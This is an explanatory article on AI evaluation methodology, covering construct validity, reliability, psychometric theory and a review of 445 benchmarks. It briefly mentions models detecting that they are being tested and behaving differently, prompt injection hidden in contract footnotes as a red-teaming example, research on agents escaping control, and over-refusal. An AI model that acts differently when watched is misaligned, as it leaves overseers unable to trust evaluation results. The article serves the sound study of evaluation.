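# How AI Evaluations Are Designed, Validated and Reported

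## What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence for a claim about an AI system, such as that it can translate legal Dutch, that it refuses to help build a bomb, or that nurses who use it make fewer mistakes. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, include datasets, user studies, simulators, audits and much else among the ways of "making evaluative claims", and for 2026 they renamed the conference's Datasets & Benchmarks track to put evaluations first. According to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), evaluators measure and anticipate how a system behaves and how it affects society so that somebody can decide how to use it. A benchmark is a narrower term for a fixed, reusable set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems.

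Burden and colleagues trace benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s. Its central idea was to hold test conditions constant so that researchers could attribute any difference in results to the systems. For a long time, choosing a test was easy. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a system built for one task has an obvious target, because its developers both train and test it on that task. General-purpose models lack such a target, so evaluators test them for broad properties such as reasoning or bias. Models now also work as agents, taking many steps with software tools, so evaluators have to decide which tools to allow and how much time to give the model.

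### From a claim to a conclusion

Suppose a company sells a language model to purchasing departments and claims that it summarises contracts well enough for a manager to read the summary instead of the contract. To reach a conclusion about this claim, an evaluator needs a construct, a task, a set of items, a protocol, a scoring rule and a score. A flaw in any of these can invalidate the conclusion without being detectable from the score.

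A testable claim specifies a system and a use. "Our AI understands contracts" specifies neither, so no result could count against it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the system's exact version and running conditions, such as its settings, tools and computing budget, among the parts of an evaluation. If a company submits its large model for testing but sells a cheaper one under the same name, the results may not apply to the product.

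The **construct** is the ability that the evaluator wants to measure but cannot observe directly. In the contract example, she decides that a good summary states every term that changes what either party owes, and adds nothing. Without the requirement to add nothing, a model that invents a penalty clause could still earn full marks. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) separates the loose bundle of meanings that people attach to a word (the background concept) from an explicit definition (the systematised concept), so that arguments about the definition don't get mixed up with arguments about the test. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template with four blanks: an amount, a concept, instances and a population. Without the template, the evaluator would most likely have forgotten to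 specify the population. She might fill in the blanks as the share of important terms correctly stated in one-page summaries of supply contracts signed by medium-sized firms.

**Task.** The evaluator then turns the construct into concrete tasks and a scoring rule, a step called operationalisation. Here, the evaluator gives the model a whole contract and asks for a one-page summary. A multiple-choice version, in which the model picks the best of four ready-made summaries, would be much easier to mark, but it would test whether the model can recognise a good summary, not whether it can write one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that automating the marking can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score.

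An item is one question or task in a test, here one contract. The evaluator collects a hundred contracts from a public archive. If the model's developers trained it on the same archive, its training data already included the test items. This is called contamination, and it can raise the model's score well above what it would be on contracts outside the training data.

**Protocol.** The protocol is the full set of operating choices, including prompts, settings, tools, budgets and scoring. Software called a harness sends the items to the model, then records and scores its answers. If the harness cuts off every document after thirty pages, the model may never receive the termination clauses, which often come near the end, and the evaluator will mark it down for omitting them. She can also inflate the model's score by tuning her prompt on the same hundred contracts that she reports on. The International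 Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools and settings meant to bring out what a model can do. Its guide recommends using separate items for tuning and for the final result.

**Scoring rule.** Each contract comes with a checklist of ten terms, and a second language model, called an LLM judge, awards a point for each term the summary gets right. The scoring fails when the judge awards the point for "liability is capped" even though the summary gives the wrong amount. Carro and colleagues distinguish the criterion (what makes a summary good) from the metric (the number that stands in for it), because an evaluator who confuses them can no longer ask whether the metric suits the purpose.

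**Score.** The model earns 870 of 1,000 points, or 87%. A model could get that score by writing 87 perfect summaries and 13 worthless ones, or by leaving at least one important term out of all 100, since 130 points were lost. A manager would treat these two models very differently, but she can't tell from the average which one she has.

**Conclusion.** The evaluator can report that, on contracts like these, the model correctly stated 87% of the terms on her checklist. She would also like to say that managers can rely on the summaries, but she never tested a manager. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same gap using a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook goes only a little beyond that result, and textbook accuracy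 can be measured directly (the paper calls this a criterion, as opposed to a construct). The claim that it has human-expert-level mathematical reasoning goes much further, because such reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, about which olympiad problems reveal little. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the result, but a benchmark score that can't support a broad claim may still support a modest one.

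### Validity, reliability and repetition

Six terms describe how such a chain can hold or fail. Theorists still disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of how people use its scores, but the working definitions are fairly simple.

| Term | Meaning | A failure in the contract test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | The degree to which a score supports claims about the construct | The judge rewards any mention of a term, right or wrong |
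| Internal validity | Freedom from errors of method within the test setting | The harness cuts off long contracts |
| External validity | The degree to which results hold outside the test setting | The test contracts are short and typed, while the buyers' are long and scanned |
| Measurement reliability | How consistent a score is across repeated measurements | The judge gives the same summary six points on Monday and nine on Tuesday |
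| Reproducibility | Getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | The company has withdrawn the model version, and nobody can rerun the test |
| Replication | Testing the same claim again with new data or an independent implementation | A second team tries a hundred fresh contracts and finds 71% |

In experiments with people, internal validity means more specifically that access to the AI system, and nothing else, caused the difference between groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes some threats unique to AI, such as control group members using a chatbot anyway or a developer updating the model halfway through the study.

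In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo define the reliability of a measurement statistically, as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between systems. The rest comes from differences between items, from some systems doing unusually well or badly on particular items, and from leftover noise. Reliability is a property of the measurement, separate from how steadily the system under test performs. If a model writes a good summary one day and a poor one the next, a good test will measure that erratic behaviour quite consistently.

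A test can be reliable without being valid. If the LLM judge simply prefers long summaries, the wordiest model will come top in ten out of ten runs, with nearly the same scores each time. Repeating the test won't reveal the mistake, because the judge makes it in every run. Truong and Koyejo make this point about a judge's position bias, a preference that depends on the order in which the answers appear. This bias can be reliable, so an analysis of reliability will miss it. To catch it, somebody has to compare the judge's marks with those of competent people.

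A test can also be reproducible without being externally valid. Suppose the evaluator publishes everything, and another laboratory reruns her code on her contracts and gets 87% again. This confirms that she calculated and recorded her result correctly. But if her hundred contracts were all short office leases, a hospital with ninety-page equipment contracts still knows very little about how well the model would handle them.

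*Principles and Guidelines* adds another kind of repetition, robustness, which means analysing the same data in a different but defensible way. It cites large studies of the social and behavioural sciences, in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. About half of published claims held up when researchers tested them on new data. These figures come from research on people, so they are not failure rates for AI benchmarks. A finding more likely to apply to AI is that reproducibility, robustness and replicability were almost uncorrelated, so success at one is a poor guide to the others.

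### Kinds of evaluation

The same claim about contracts could lead to quite different tests.

- A **benchmark** runs the model on a fixed set of contracts and scores the summaries against a fixed rule.
- An **agent test** gives the model a goal, such as finding every contract that expires this year and drafting the notices, and scores what it achieves over many steps with the help of a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools.
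- In **red-teaming**, people or automated attackers try to make the system fail, for instance by hiding an instruction in a contract's footnotes.
- A **user study** measures what people do with the system under study conditions, and in its strongest form assigns them at random to work with or without it.
- A **field trial** measures what happens when a purchasing department uses the system in its ordinary work.

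The choice of method affects the result. The US standards institute NIST (2025) published example scores for three chat applications, each of which it tested with prepared prompts, with adversarial testers and with ordinary users doing realistic tasks. Higher scores meant more risk, up to a maximum of 10. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the prepared prompts, 3.39 with adversarial testers and 2.80 with ordinary users. An application for discussing television series without spoilers showed the reverse order, at 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. The evidence is thin, because the meal planner had only eight prepared prompts and the television application three, and the scores from the human sessions also included questionnaire answers. NIST calls its sessions with ordinary users "field testing", but their set scenarios and questionnaires bring them closer to a user study as defined here. Still, anyone relying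 on the prepared prompts alone would have worried more about the meal planner, although the television application scored higher on the other two tests.

Most published work uses benchmarks. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers and found that 57% belonged to the benchmarking tradition, while about 3% measured effects in real use. They chose the papers to show the range of approaches, not as a census. They also found that different communities use the same terms to mean different things. A regulator may use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model is safe to release, while an employer may mean a test of whether it can take over a task. "Evals" is even looser and can mean automated benchmarks, safety tests or almost any structured assessment.

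All these kinds of evaluation can test either capability, which is what a system can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, the contract model might find the liability cap whenever a user asks for it, yet usually leave it out of summaries because it favours brevity. It would pass a capability test, but its summaries would still mislead the manager. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the difference mathematically. The higher a system's capability relative to an item's difficulty, the more likely it is to succeed. But a system can have too little or too much of a propensity, so each item has a lower and an upper bound. A model that is too unwilling to take risks will refuse to summarise an ambiguous clause, and one that is too willing will guess. In experiments on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's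 knowledge, systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in ways that their propensities predicted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides material for more such tests, in which an evaluator uses instructions to move a system along a scale from −3 to +3 and scores its responses at each setting.

Propensity tests are meant to show what a model usually does, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The International Network cautions that the model's behaviour may then change, which would make the results a poor guide to how it usually behaves.

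### Who relies on the results

Developers use scores to decide what to train next. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that if a test doesn't measure the ability developers care about, more training may amount to teaching to the test. The contract company could spend a year raising its checklist score without its customers noticing any improvement.

Buyers often have little besides evaluation reports to guide them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of these reports. An inflated score can leave them with a missed renewal date or an uncapped liability. When a score is too low, they go on paying lawyers for reading that a model could have done.

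The EU AI Act names benchmarks as one indicator regulators can use to decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, and developers of those models have considerably more legal obligations. An evaluation that understates a model's abilities could let a dangerous model escape these obligations, while one that overstates them could impose compliance costs on the developer of a harmless model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) argues that officials and investors already act on exaggerated interpretations of benchmark results. It has the same four authors as *Measurement to Meaning*, so the two works count as one source on this point. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that people who overestimate AI deploy it hastily and rely on it too heavily, while those who underestimate it grow complacent and spend too little on safety.

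## Defining what is measured and arguing that the test measures it

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s because they were testing people for qualities, such as anxiety, that nobody could measure directly. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with "reasoning" and "harmlessness". The evaluator in the contract example could check a summary against the contract, but she has nothing comparable to check a reasoning score against. She therefore has to argue that the test measures reasoning, and other people have to be able to challenge her argument.

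### Networks of expected relations

Before 1955, psychologists usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome people already cared about. For example, an employer can use a test with wooden blocks because it predicts job performance, without caring what the test measures. This approach fails when no available outcome adequately measures the quality, or construct, in question. For such cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed the nomological network, a system of expected relations that ties a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network gives the construct its meaning and yields predictions about test scores.

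Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none.) This shows that X predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imagined results. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

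They also show how to put rough bounds on validity. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) reflects something other than creativity, so at most 84% reflects creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, a tentative lower bound for that share is 36%. A range of 36% to 84% is wide, but it is more informative than calling the test "valid", and an AI evaluator could do the same calculation with scores from many models.

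In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named the two patterns that such arguments depend on. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. For example, an evaluator could test models for reasoning and for factual recall, using both multiple-choice and open questions. If multiple-choice reasoning scores correlate more strongly with multiple-choice recall scores than with open-ended reasoning scores, the test probably measures skill at multiple choice. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real failure of discriminant evidence. Some mathematics scores correlate with how often particular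 numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning.

Convergent evidence can mislead when the tests share a flaw. Scores on two reasoning benchmarks with questions copied from the same websites will agree closely, and both benchmarks will favour models that memorised those websites.

### What the evidence is supposed to prove

In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that construct validity covers every kind of evidence about what a score means, including the consequences of using it. On this view, the maker of an AI reasoning test would have to both show that its scores fit the expected network of relationships and study what happens when companies or regulators act on them. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one word for two incompatible concerns. The objection has some force, because publishing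 the results of an accurate test of whether models can design poisons might do harm without making the scores less accurate.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as evaluating an argument. Anyone who wants to use a score states each inference and assumption that leads from the test-taker's responses to the final claim, then checks whether the argument is complete and its assumptions plausible. Kane counts a poorly defined interpretation as invalid, so "our model can reason" would fail whatever the data showed. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that this approach offers little help in working out what reasoning is, and notes that Kane himself relies on nomological networks for theoretical constructs.

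Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For an AI test of reasoning, this means that models must have a real property corresponding to "reasoning", and that more of it must produce higher scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models. Researchers who study the models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or adding numbers, rather than for anything as broad as reasoning. Truong and Koyejo adopt the condition anyway, but they acknowledge that substantively different networks can produce the same test responses. Score data alone can therefore never show that a test meets the condition, so they too gather several kinds of evidence.

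The accounts differ on how to treat a test that works for unknown reasons. Suppose that scores on a set of logic puzzles reliably predict which models make good legal assistants, and nobody knows why. Cronbach and Meehl would say that the puzzles have predictive validity, but that this supports no claim about a construct. Borsboom and colleagues would say that nobody has shown the puzzles to measure anything. The psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, whose view Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow, would accept the test for choosing legal assistants because it is useful for that. A buyer can follow Lissitz and Samuelsen until developers start training their models on logic puzzles. The scores may then stop predicting how well models do legal work, and only someone with a theory of why they had predicted it could have foreseen the change.

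Evaluators from all these schools of thought collect much the same evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues sort it into five kinds, and Truong and Koyejo use the same categories.

| Kind of evidence | Question about a test of scientific reasoning | One way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the questions cover the relevant parts of science? | Experts map each question to a topic and look for gaps |
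| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard (concurrent) or predict a later outcome (predictive)? | Correlate them with results on real graduate exams |
| Construct | Do the parts of the test hang together as theory predicts (structural), and do scores show the convergent and discriminant patterns? | Look for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right, and compare scores with those on other tests |
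| External | Do the results hold in other formats and settings? | Ask the same things as open questions |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Follow up the decisions and the people they affected |

Some of this evidence may be impossible to obtain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the scheme to evaluations of whether AI agents could escape human control. It leaves out criterion evidence because no accepted standard exists for the constructs being measured. It also leaves out consequences because it examines whether the claims are valid, not how society uses the evaluations. Other evidence exists, but developers don't release it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that outsiders can't examine a test's internal structure if they see only the average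 score and not the result on each question.

### One word, two definitions

Evidence can't settle a dispute between people who mean different things by the same word. Cronbach and Meehl describe two users of a test of aggressiveness. One means open attacks on other people, while the other also counts repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one of them that the test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't.

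Wallach and colleagues adapted a framework with four levels from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The first level is the background concept, which covers a word's loose meanings, and the second is the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition. The third is the measurement instrument, which consists of the questions, marking guidelines and formulas, and the fourth is the measurements, which are the resulting numbers. According to *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, worries about validity arise from mismatches between these levels.

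*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives harmlessness as an example of a concept with a contested definition. A security team at an AI company and a group of hospital clinicians might both evaluate the same chatbot. They would share the background concept that a chatbot shouldn't hurt people. Hurting people includes helping a poisoner, insulting a user, giving bad medical advice and encouraging somebody's delusions.

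The teams define harmlessness differently. The security team calls a chatbot harmless if it gives no practical help with any of ten listed crimes, while the clinicians call it harmless if it leaves users no worse off than if they had never asked. A parent might write that a child has swallowed some tablets and ask how many would be dangerous. If the chatbot refuses to discuss it, the security team counts the refusal as harmless, but the clinicians count it as a serious failure because it may delay treatment.

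So their tests also differ. The security team writes 500 requests for help with crimes and has an LLM judge mark each reply as a refusal or as help. It reports that the chatbot refused 97% of the requests. The clinicians write 200 conversations with worried patients, and two doctors rate the likely effect of each reply from −2 to +2. The average rating is −0.3, which means the doctors judged the replies slightly harmful on average. Both teams may have measured what they set out to measure, even though a newspaper could present their results as contradictory.

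Separating the levels makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. If another security team used the same definition with its own 500 requests and found only 80% refusals, the difference would come from the requests or the marking. Wallach and colleagues warn that when two teams use different definitions, a difference in results could come from the definitions, the instruments or both.

Many benchmark makers don't explicitly define what they are measuring. Wallach and colleagues discuss StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping whose makers gave only a loose definition and then relied on crowdworkers. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, and they may have disagreed. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a similar split over mathematics. Software engineers may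 want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while cognitive scientists may want to compare it with human thinking.

An explicit definition also lets people who can't read code take part. A patient who couldn't follow the security team's scoring script could still object to the team's definition. The framework doesn't specify which definition to choose, though, and a company can use it to systematise a self-serving definition of harmlessness as well as an honest one.

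### A validity argument and its weak points

Suppose the company wants to release the chatbot to the public because of the security team's result. In Kane's form, the company's argument would be as follows.

1. *Scoring.* The judge marked the replies correctly, so the chatbot refused 97% of the 500 requests.
2. *Generalisation.* It would refuse about 97% of all requests for help with the ten crimes.
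3. *Explanation.* It refuses them because they ask for criminal help, and not for some unrelated reason.
4. *Extrapolation.* It will behave in the same way with real users.
5. *Decision.* A chatbot that refuses 97% of such requests is safe enough to release.

To support the scoring premise, the company needs experts to mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's marks. The obvious objection is that a judge that relies on apologies to identify refusals will miscount replies in which the chatbot apologises and then gives the recipe anyway. If the experts recheck 100 supposed refusals and find useful criminal help in four, about 19 of the 485 refusals are probably false. The refusal rate falls only from 97% to 93%, but the number of failures more than doubles, from 15 to about 34.

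Generalising from the test requires what Cronbach and Meehl call content validity. The company has to define the universe of relevant requests and sample from it systematically, and should ideally repeat the test with a fresh sample. A critic might discover that the team wrote only 25 requests and made the other 475 by changing a few words in each. The test would then provide much less information than 500 independently written requests would. The requests might also all be in polite English, or the chatbot might have seen them in training.

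A chatbot that refuses everything would score 100%, so the explanation premise needs discriminant evidence. The team could add innocent requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If the chatbot refuses many of these, it may be reacting to words like "kill". Rewriting the criminal requests without any alarming words would be an experiment closer to Borsboom's condition. If refusals then fell sharply, the words had been causing much of the score.

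Extrapolation is harder to support because the evidence must come from outside the original test, such as from red-teaming or a closely monitored trial. Real users rephrase a request after a refusal, or split it into parts that each look harmless. The chatbot may also detect the test and behave better than usual.

The decision depends on facts that a refusal rate leaves out, such as how bad the failures were, how many requests the model will receive, whether users could find the same help elsewhere, and how much refusals harm people with legitimate questions. All 15 failures might concern the worst crime on the list. If the public sends a million requests a day and one in a thousand asks for criminal help, a 3% failure rate means 30 harmful answers every day. The hospital clinicians could accept every earlier premise and still reject the release, because the definition never included the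 harms that worry them.

Even if the company supports each premise separately, the argument as a whole may fail. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) examines what justifies joining two claims that each have their own support. In this example, the experts may have checked the judge only on single replies in English, while the evidence about real users comes from long conversations in six languages, marked by the same judge. The premises about scoring and extrapolation would then each have evidence, but nobody would have shown that the judge works on long conversations.

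### Can any test stand for general ability?

Unlike the chatbot argument, which concerned a list of ten crimes, claims about general ability have no list of what they cover. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general-purpose abilities such as "language understanding", because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose rooms follow no system and whose door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

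Raji and colleagues base part of their case on how researchers built two famous benchmarks. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, was known as a general test of visual object recognition, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE, a set of language tasks, started from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. Its creators filtered these largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats, and Raji and colleagues found no theory of language behind the selection. In January 2021 Microsoft nevertheless called a model's above-human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, "an important milestone toward general AI".

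Better sampling could repair some of these faults, but Raji and colleagues also argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark cannot, even in principle, make it a measure of general ability. A finite sample can support conclusions about a much larger population if that population is well defined. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because they know who counts as a voter. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that "language understanding" includes, so nobody can say what a sample of tasks represents. Read this way, the critique challenges the generalisation premise, and it is strongest where the construct is vaguest. Because it concerns what scores can show, it doesn't depend on how capable models are, and a single score is still poor evidence of "general" ability even though today's models can do far more than those of 2021.

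Raji and colleagues propose using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, including audits, error analysis and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had instead required that a test of general intelligence be shown to predict success on a range of real-world tasks. Evidence could then count against the claim that a test measures general intelligence, although somebody would still have to choose the range of tasks.

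Salaudeen and colleagues would keep the benchmark and narrow the claim, as in their olympiad example. They use GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to show what evidence is needed to support narrower and broader claims.

- If the claim is only that a model can answer questions of this type, the evaluator needs mainly content and external evidence. GPQA does fairly well on content, because experts wrote the questions and outperform non-experts on them, though some subfields may be missing.
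- If the claim is that the model can answer scientific questions in general, she also needs criterion evidence. The GPQA paper's human expert scores help, but it offers no evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance.
- If the claim is that the model has general reasoning ability, she needs all five kinds. The GPQA paper doesn't establish whether the questions test reasoning or specialist knowledge and memory.

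This reply defends the benchmark but hardly addresses Raji and colleagues' main point. Salaudeen and colleagues say that a claim about a construct needs a nomological network, and that nobody has yet worked one out explicitly for AI. Until somebody does, a claim that a model has general reasoning ability has much weaker support than a claim about how well it answers chemistry questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is part of a line of work that tries to fill this gap by measuring underlying abilities instead of performance on particular sets of tasks.

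### Do human theories fit models?

Freiesleben suggests taking a network from human psychology, starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. Narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory are in the middle, and a general factor at the top explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and combine the results into a reasoning score. Then they would check whether, across many models, this score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

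The objection is that such theories and their tests assume things about people that may not be true of models. Someone who can solve hard equations can nearly always solve easy ones, so an examiner can skip the easy ones and still give a meaningful total. A model might solve the hard equations but fail some of the easy ones, so its total would reveal little about what it can do. Examiners also ask each question only once, because a person who understands it will usually understand it when it is reworded. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. A test designed for people may also measure a model's memory if the questions were in its training data. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats this as a problem of external validity, since a test that is valid for people may be invalid for other kinds of test-takers. In 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues,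 whom Freiesleben cites, went further and called on researchers to stop giving models human tests and to develop tests specifically for AI.

The best reply is that evaluators can borrow the method behind human tests without naively transferring the tests to AI, which Wallach and colleagues explicitly advise against. They want to borrow the habit of defining a concept, deriving predictions from the definition and checking them. One such prediction is that models that pass hard items also pass easy ones, which an evaluator can check by including both. Freiesleben gives a reason to start from human theories still. When people hear that a model can "reason", they assume that it has the related abilities a human reasoner would have. A network based on human abilities shows where this assumption is wrong. Some studies, for example, suggest that models can score very high on reasoning but have very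 low working memory.

A mismatch like that could mean that the benchmarks are bad or that the human theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. This is reasonable for a single surprising result, but if researchers always blamed the benchmarks, no evidence could count against the human theory. If the mismatch persists across several independently built tests of each ability, they should conclude that the theory doesn't fit models.

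Freiesleben points out that researchers can easily give one model hundreds of tests, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit more than a few. But psychologists can recruit thousands of people. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists small samples of models and violated statistical assumptions among the obstacles to using psychometric methods on AI. Ten versions of one company's model are not independent samples, so a correlation between test scores across them may mostly reflect their shared training.

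Evaluators can't rely on psychology for proven tests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. An evaluator who gives a model a well-known human test may therefore have to validate it from scratch. If success on hard items doesn't predict success on easy ones, she should report the two groups separately, because a combined score would hide failures on easy items, which users least expect.

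## What reviews of published benchmarks have found

Outsiders can challenge a validity argument only if the benchmark's makers have written it down. In a review of 445 language model benchmarks published in November 2025, Bean and colleagues counted how many makers do this, along with other practices that affect construct validity.

The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 (from 2020 for the three language conferences). A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, discarded papers that didn't introduce a benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. In a check on 50 articles, it wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review. Twenty-nine experts then applied the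 criteria by hand, dropped benchmarks that only repackaged older ones, and kept 445. One expert read each paper and filled in a codebook, a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measures, its tasks, its scoring and its makers' claims.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.15 |
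| Draws items at random from a defined set, at least in part | 17.1% | 0.12 |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |
| Offers evidence of its own validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |

Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, meaning that other people define the same thing differently or that no clear definition exists. Including the papers that gave no definition, about 59% of all benchmarks lacked an agreed definition. A contested definition isn't necessarily the benchmark maker's fault. Someone who builds a test of harmlessness, for example, can't settle what the word means.

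A complete real-world task might be writing a correct database query from a plain-English request. Far more benchmarks (40.7%) used at least some constructed tasks than used complete real-world ones. One constructed task is reading an invented conversation and answering questions about what each speaker believes. Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of benchmarks compared their results with a more realistic setting, but the raw counts in their appendix suggest that most of these made no comparison. The experts recorded a comparison for only 23 papers, and for 119 others they answered that the benchmark was itself realistic.

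Bean and colleagues report that 12.3% of the benchmarks were built using only convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is readily available, and another 27.0% were built using it in part. Those figures add up to 39.3%, but later in the paper they put the share that used convenience sampling at 27.0%. They illustrate the risk of this method with a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it reveals little about how the model handles larger ones.

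### How far the coders agreed

To measure agreement between coders, Bean and colleagues had two experts code each of 46 randomly chosen papers. They used a form of kappa that is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by answering at random, and 1 when they always agree. For a yes-or-no question, it is twice the share of agreements, minus one. The mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate.

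Agreement was much lower than the mean on several of the questions behind the best-known figures. Two experts reading the same paper agreed on whether it defined what it measured only 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The 78.2% figure therefore depends heavily on what each expert counted as a definition, and the figures for realistic tasks and sampling are almost as unreliable. The human-baseline figure is more reliable. The 16.0% for statistics has no agreement figure, but it should be easier to see whether a paper reports a margin of error than to judge whether a task is realistic.

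### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They tested these on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems from 2021.

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Clearly described as school problems in basic arithmetic that probe informal reasoning, but with no separate measure of the two skills that make them hard, reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
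| Measure only that phenomenon | Also requires calculation; the makers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
| Construct a representative dataset | Problem writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions to catch models that are sensitive to phrasing |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | No reused data, because the makers had every problem written from scratch |
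| Prepare for contamination | No held-out problems, and no canary string (a unique marker that helps developers keep a test out of training data) |
| Use statistical methods to compare models | A large sample, with standard deviations over several runs |
| Analyse errors | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | An explanation of how it improves on older mathematics sets, but not of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

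Some of these gaps had practical effects. If one laboratory lets a model use a calculator and another doesn't, they may get different scores for the same model. Bean and colleagues suggest having models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring software to calculate. Other researchers later classified the errors that models made on GSM8K and used the results to improve models. GSM8K's makers could have started this work earlier. Models also did markedly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because of contamination.

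Despite all this, Bean and colleagues call GSM8K "generally valid" for measuring performance on school mathematics. Their main reservation is that people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, the same kind of unsupported inference as in the olympiad example.

### Does missing evidence mean a bad test?

Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless" and oversold because they systematically lack construct validity, or evidence for it. Bean and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim on their website: "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

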